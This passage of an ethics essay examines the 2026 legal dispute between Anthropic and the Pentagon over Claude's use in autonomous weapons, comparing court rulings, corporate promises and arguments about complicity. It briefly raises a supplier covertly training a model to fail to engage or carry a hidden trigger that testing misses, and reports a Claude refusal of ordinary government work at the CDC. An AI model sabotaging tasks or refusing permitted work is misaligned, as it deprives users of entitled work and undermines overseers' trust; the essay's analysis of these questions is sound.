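Both rulings could be correct because the two laws differ, but the judges also described some of the same events very differently. Katsas described a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude from an overseas military operation. Lin wrote that an unnamed Anthropic executive made a comment to a software supplier, and that Amodei then confirmed the company had no objection to how the military had used Claude. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) identifies the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, based on media reports that Anthropic put in the record.

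On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks they probably will, because the full court has reversed similar rulings three times since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November, and the second designation remained in force. Neither court had to decide whether anyone should put Claude in an autonomous weapon.

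### Reasons that could lapse

Amodei told the department in his emails that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, given how grave a mistake could be. He said the limits came from what Anthropic knew about its models and how they fail, and that he wasn't second-guessing the department about military operations. In its public statement of 26 February, Anthropic said that some uses are beyond what today's technology can do safely and reliably. It also said that fully autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defence but need guardrails that don't exist yet, and that it had offered to work with the department to make these weapons more reliable.

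These are all contingent objections. Anthropic offered to help improve the weapons, which a company that thought it wrong for any machine to kill a person would be unlikely to do. Its argument also expresses worry about American troops and civilians but leaves out the people fighting on the other side, whose claims matter to Sparrow and to Skerker and colleagues.

Amodei made another argument in an essay published in January, warning that governments, even democratic ones, could use AI to establish totalitarian rule. Better engineering would increase this danger, because a reliable and obedient weapon is more useful to a tyrant than an unreliable one. But this argument is still about likely effects, and the danger would shrink if the law gave courts and parliaments real control over such weapons. Nothing Anthropic said in the dispute is clearly an objection in principle to autonomous weapons.

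That doesn't make its refusal weak. A drug company that has tested a medicine only on adults should refuse to sell it for newborns, even if it sees nothing wrong with giving medicine to babies. But a company with a conditional objection should explain what would satisfy it. Anthropic's statement includes no error rate, test or form of oversight that would be enough, so the department couldn't know when the limit would end.

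The statement also says that, without proper oversight, autonomous weapons can't be relied on to show the critical judgement that professional troops show every day. Suppose a car doesn't slow down at a checkpoint. A soldier might notice that the driver is a frightened old man who has probably pressed the accelerator instead of the brake, and jump aside rather than shoot. Nobody can yet show that a language model would notice such things reliably.

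But the comparison is unfair in one respect, because it compares unsupervised machines with supervised troops. Soldiers have officers, comrades who may report them and courts that can try them, and many still fall short, as the Army's survey in Iraq found. It would be fairer to compare soldiers with machines under equally good oversight. The comparison also has little bearing on a gun that shoots down missiles at sea, which needs no such judgement.

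### Elected authority and the missile that won't wait

The department's best argument is that officials who answer to the public must decide when to use force, because voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic. American law doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons. If suppliers could override those officials, the limits of national defence would depend on the consciences of a few executives in San Francisco. A ship might carry software from ten companies, each with its own list of forbidden uses, and its captain would have to remember every list during an attack.

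As an example of what this could mean, Michael told the court that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them, in real time, for permission to make an exception to one of the limits. A ballistic missile fired from 1,000 kilometres away arrives in roughly ten minutes. Lin saw no sign that Anthropic had wanted any part in military decisions beyond its usage policy, and the offer was meant to make that policy more flexible. Even so, no navy should depend on reaching someone in California by phone. The example supports writing an exception for missile defence into the contract beforehand, but it doesn't show that the contract should have had no limits.

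Elected officials' authority over the army doesn't extend to everyone who might sell it something. A printer who refuses to print recruiting posters hasn't taken command of the army, which can go to another printer. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and Amodei offered to help the department move to one of them. Anthropic also disclosed its limits from the beginning. The case would be quite different if it had accepted the "all lawful uses" clause and then secretly trained Claude to miss its targets.

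This reply gets weaker as armies come to depend on a few models. If only one company could make usable ammunition, its refusal to sell would amount to a veto on war, and a legislature would be right to regulate the company or have the state make its own ammunition. In 2026, though, the department still had a choice of suppliers.

NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the department has also said it doesn't intend to use Claude for either of the disputed purposes. If so, accepting the limits would have restricted it little for the time being. The department could say it was defending its right to decide, but Anthropic could reply that the next secretary may intend something else. It could add that a "lawful" use requirement offers little protection where Congress has passed no law and the department writes its own policy.

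The department's other argument concerns Claude itself. In a passage MeriTalk quotes, Katsas wrote that a critical defence system that relied on Claude might "fail to engage" because Anthropic can enforce its wishes through training. Lin found that a delivered model doesn't change and that the department tests each new one before using it. But Anthropic trains each new model, and the experiments on fine-tuned models show how easily tests can miss a rare trigger, so a sailor whose life depends on the system has reason to worry.

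But the same uncertainty supports Amodei. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Katsas said the model was still unpredictable and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". If the department can't tell whether Claude will refuse to fire at a missile, it also can't tell whether Claude will fire at an airliner. The department might say that a supplier's deliberate restriction is worse than a random mistake, because the supplier can choose when it takes effect. That would be a reason to distrust Anthropic in particular, but it wouldn't make any model safe enough to fire on its own.

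### What Anthropic trains Claude to refuse

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new version of Claude's constitution, a document it uses in training that describes the character and values it tries to give the model. One passage says that just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. The reasoning is that a coup needs the cooperation of many people, who can stop it by refusing, and that this check could disappear if AI did their work.

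Anthropic also allows Claude to act as a conscientious objector. Claude may openly decline a task it judges seriously unethical, but it shouldn't lie, sabotage the work or resist retraining or shutdown. An officer would want a soldier to refuse orders in roughly the same way, because the officer can't plan around someone who only pretends to obey.

The comparison with a soldier fails on the question of consent. Anthropic admits in the constitution that Claude can't consent or quit as a human employee can and isn't paid, and that this raises serious ethical concerns if Claude can be wronged. It describes Claude's moral status as deeply uncertain. None of the reasons Anthropic gave the department concerned Claude's interests. If Claude has interests, fighting could be worse for it than for a machine designed to enjoy combat, because Anthropic has trained Claude to care about avoiding harm.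 But research on AI consciousness shows that the evidence for such interests is weak, and it would be odd to rest the case against the department on it.

The constitution lists a few things Claude must never do, such as helping make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons capable of mass casualties. Autonomous weapons aren't on the list. Anthropic's limit on them was in the usage policy, which Lin describes as purely contractual, since Anthropic couldn't enforce it technically or see how the department used the model.

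The constitution also covers only Anthropic's mainline, general-access models, and the company says that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. The department used specialised models called Claude Gov. Katsas relied partly on constitutional training to show that Anthropic manipulates Claude, and also cited times when Claude had refused government users. The government's lawyers repeatedly raised one refusal at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which Lin says had been using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. So the department may have feared a disposition that was weaker or absent in its own version.

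This should also worry people on the other side of the dispute. If the military version doesn't refuse to help with an illegitimate seizure of power, the safeguard is missing from the version most useful to someone planning one. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing how Claude Gov responds to such orders, or at least letting an independent body with the right clearances test it.

### What OpenAI and Google promised

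OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, made its own deal with the department hours after the government acted against Anthropic, as Texas Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) notes. OpenAI said it also opposed using its models to direct autonomous weapons. But its published contract terms allow all lawful purposes and bar the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Department policy calls for appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force, which doesn't always mean that a person approves each attack. The clause therefore forbids very little that existing rules didn't already forbid, although OpenAI says the contract holds the department to those rules as they stood at signing.

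OpenAI relies more on practical controls. It runs the models only in the cloud, uses its own safety software, and keeps employees with security clearances involved. A model in the cloud can't steer a drone whose radio link the enemy has jammed, so this excludes one important kind of autonomous weapon, but the model could still assign targets to drones from a distance. In an internal memo, Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge. It is odd that the department accepted this arrangement, because a company that keeps running the model and its safety software has more practical power over it than Anthropic had over a model it had handed over.

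Google once went further than either company. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, which used Google's software to help the military analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and published AI principles in which it promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people. The promise reads like an objection in principle, since it made no exception for weapons that work well.

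In February 2025 Google removed its promise not to develop AI for weapons. Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote that countries were competing globally for AI leadership, that democracies should lead, and that they should work with companies on AI that supports national security. In 2018 Hassabis had signed a public pledge never to take part in developing lethal autonomous weapons. Google's change doesn't break his pledge, but it makes it easier for someone else at the company to develop such weapons.

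Google worded its promise as a matter of principle but dropped it in less than seven years, while Anthropic kept its conditional promise under threats that could have ruined the company. A promise's wording is evidently a poor guide to how long a company will keep it. A law would protect people better than either promise, because a company can't repeal a law when its competitors catch up.

### Helping someone else to do wrong

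If Anthropic had agreed, it wouldn't have fired any weapon itself, so any wrong on its part would have been complicity, which means knowingly contributing to a wrong that somebody else commits. Catholic moral theologians filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and their tradition has studied complicity for centuries. It distinguishes formal cooperation, in which the helper shares the wrongdoer's aim, from material cooperation, in which he doesn't. Material cooperation can be permissible if the help is remote enough and the reason for it is good enough. In 1679 Pope Innocent XI condemned the view that a servant commits no grave sin by bringing a ladder so that his master can climb through a window and rape a girl, if the servant helps only because he is afraid of losing his job.

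A company threatened with ruin is somewhat like the servant, and fear of ruin wouldn't excuse it for helping with murder. But the servant knows exactly what his master is about to do, whereas Anthropic knew only that the department wanted the freedom to use Claude in ways that might be harmless or terrible. Complicity also requires that the other person is doing wrong, so a company that supplies an autonomous weapon isn't complicit if the government uses it rightly.

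Anthropic's stated reason doesn't depend on complicity, though. A garage that knows a car's brakes are faulty shouldn't hire it out, even to a careful driver with a good reason for his journey, because that would itself be reckless. If Amodei was right about how often Claude fails, Anthropic would itself have done wrong by supplying it for autonomous weapons. This argument is also more useful to engineers, who usually know more about a product's faults than about a government's plans.

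It is harder to say why complicity should begin only at full autonomy. RedState reports that Anthropic allowed the military to use Claude to develop weapons. Suppose a model proposes 600 targets and one officer has ten hours to review them, or one minute each. He will trust the model on many of them. The weapon isn't autonomous, because a human has approved every strike, but the model's mistakes will kill people almost as surely as if it had fired the weapon itself. A company that refuses full autonomy because its model is unreliable has the same reason to ask how much time the officer gets.

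### If someone else will build it anyway

In 1973, the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a chemist called George who is out of work and has a family to support. A colleague offers him a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague points out that the work will go ahead anyway, and that if George refuses, the job will go to a man who will pursue it with more zeal. Williams thought this reasoning ignores the importance of the fact that George would be acting against the commitments that make his life his own.

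Williams was writing about a person's integrity, and it isn't clear that a company can have integrity. But the argument George hears is also weaker than it looks, because it assumes that someone else will certainly do the work if he refuses. Suppose an autonomous weapon would wrongly kill 80 people if a careful company built it and 100 if a careless one did. If there is a 90 per cent chance that the careless company takes over when the careful one refuses, refusing leads to 90 expected deaths and building the weapon leads to 80, so the careful company should build it. If the chance is only 70 per cent, refusing leads to 70 expected deaths and is better. The two choices are equal at 80 per cent. No company knows the probability that precisely, and one that stands to earn $200 million from the work has a motive to overestimate it.

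The department found a replacement for Anthropic within hours. After Google left Project Maven, other contractors, including Palantir, took over the work. These cases suggest that replacement is often quick, though neither shows what a replacement would do with a fully autonomous weapon.

A refusal can also change what other people do. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the D.C. Circuit's opinion. If every laboratory agrees because it expects the others to, they may all build something none of them wanted, and the first to refuse makes it easier for the next. The government's reaction made refusing harder. Henderson warned that a contractor must now accept the secretary's demands or risk being officially labeled a threat to national security.

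The government can't consistently argue that "someone else will do it" either. If Claude was easy to replace, the country lost little when Anthropic refused, and no emergency justified threatening the company. If Claude was hard to replace, the refusal kept a capable model out of certain weapons for a while, and the argument was false. Hegseth said he had plenty of other vendors and, in the same meeting, threatened to use a law meant for products the country can't do without.

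Anthropic has a similar difficulty. Like George's colleague, it argues that the work will probably happen anyway, so companies focused on safety should be among the leaders in building powerful AI. Anthropic can consistently accept this argument for chatbots and reject it for weapons if it thinks its involvement improves chatbots but wouldn't improve weapons. But it offered to help make autonomous weapons more reliable, which suggests it thought it could improve those too. Its most consistent position would be to do the research but not supply the product until the research succeeds.

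### Whether engineers must refuse

Fleischman wants computer scientists to condemn work on autonomous weapons, and the pledge that Hassabis signed commits thousands of researchers to staying out of it. The code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, the largest society of computer scientists, is less strict. The code, revised in 2018, requires members who intend a system to do harm to make sure that the harm is ethically justified, but it doesn't require them to refuse all work on weapons.

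Engineers don't have a duty to refuse all work on autonomous weapons, because some of these weapons have a permissible use, such as shooting down drones before they reach a city's flats. Someone who accepts Sparrow's argument about respect, or the argument from the martial contract, could still hold that engineers must refuse to build machines that hunt people. But both arguments have serious gaps, so this narrower duty is uncertain.

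A narrower duty is much easier to defend. Engineers should refuse to supply a system for a lethal task when they have good reason to think it can't do the task safely, when nobody has tested it in realistic conditions, or when their employer is misleading the customer about its faults. Soldiers have a similar duty to refuse manifestly unlawful orders, which leaves them free to follow most orders. An engineer who refuses has less to lose than a soldier, who may go to prison. The dozen people who left Google over Project Maven had skills that other employers wanted. A programmer on a work visa has a better excuse for staying, because she may have to leave the country if she resigns.

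An engineer who improves a general model such as Claude often can't tell whether she is helping to build a weapon, so it would be pointless to ask her to refuse to build one. But she can ask her employer which uses it permits and whether the military version of the model has the same safeguards as the public one. If the employer won't tell her, its silence is some evidence about what she may be contributing to, and she can decide whether to continue the work.
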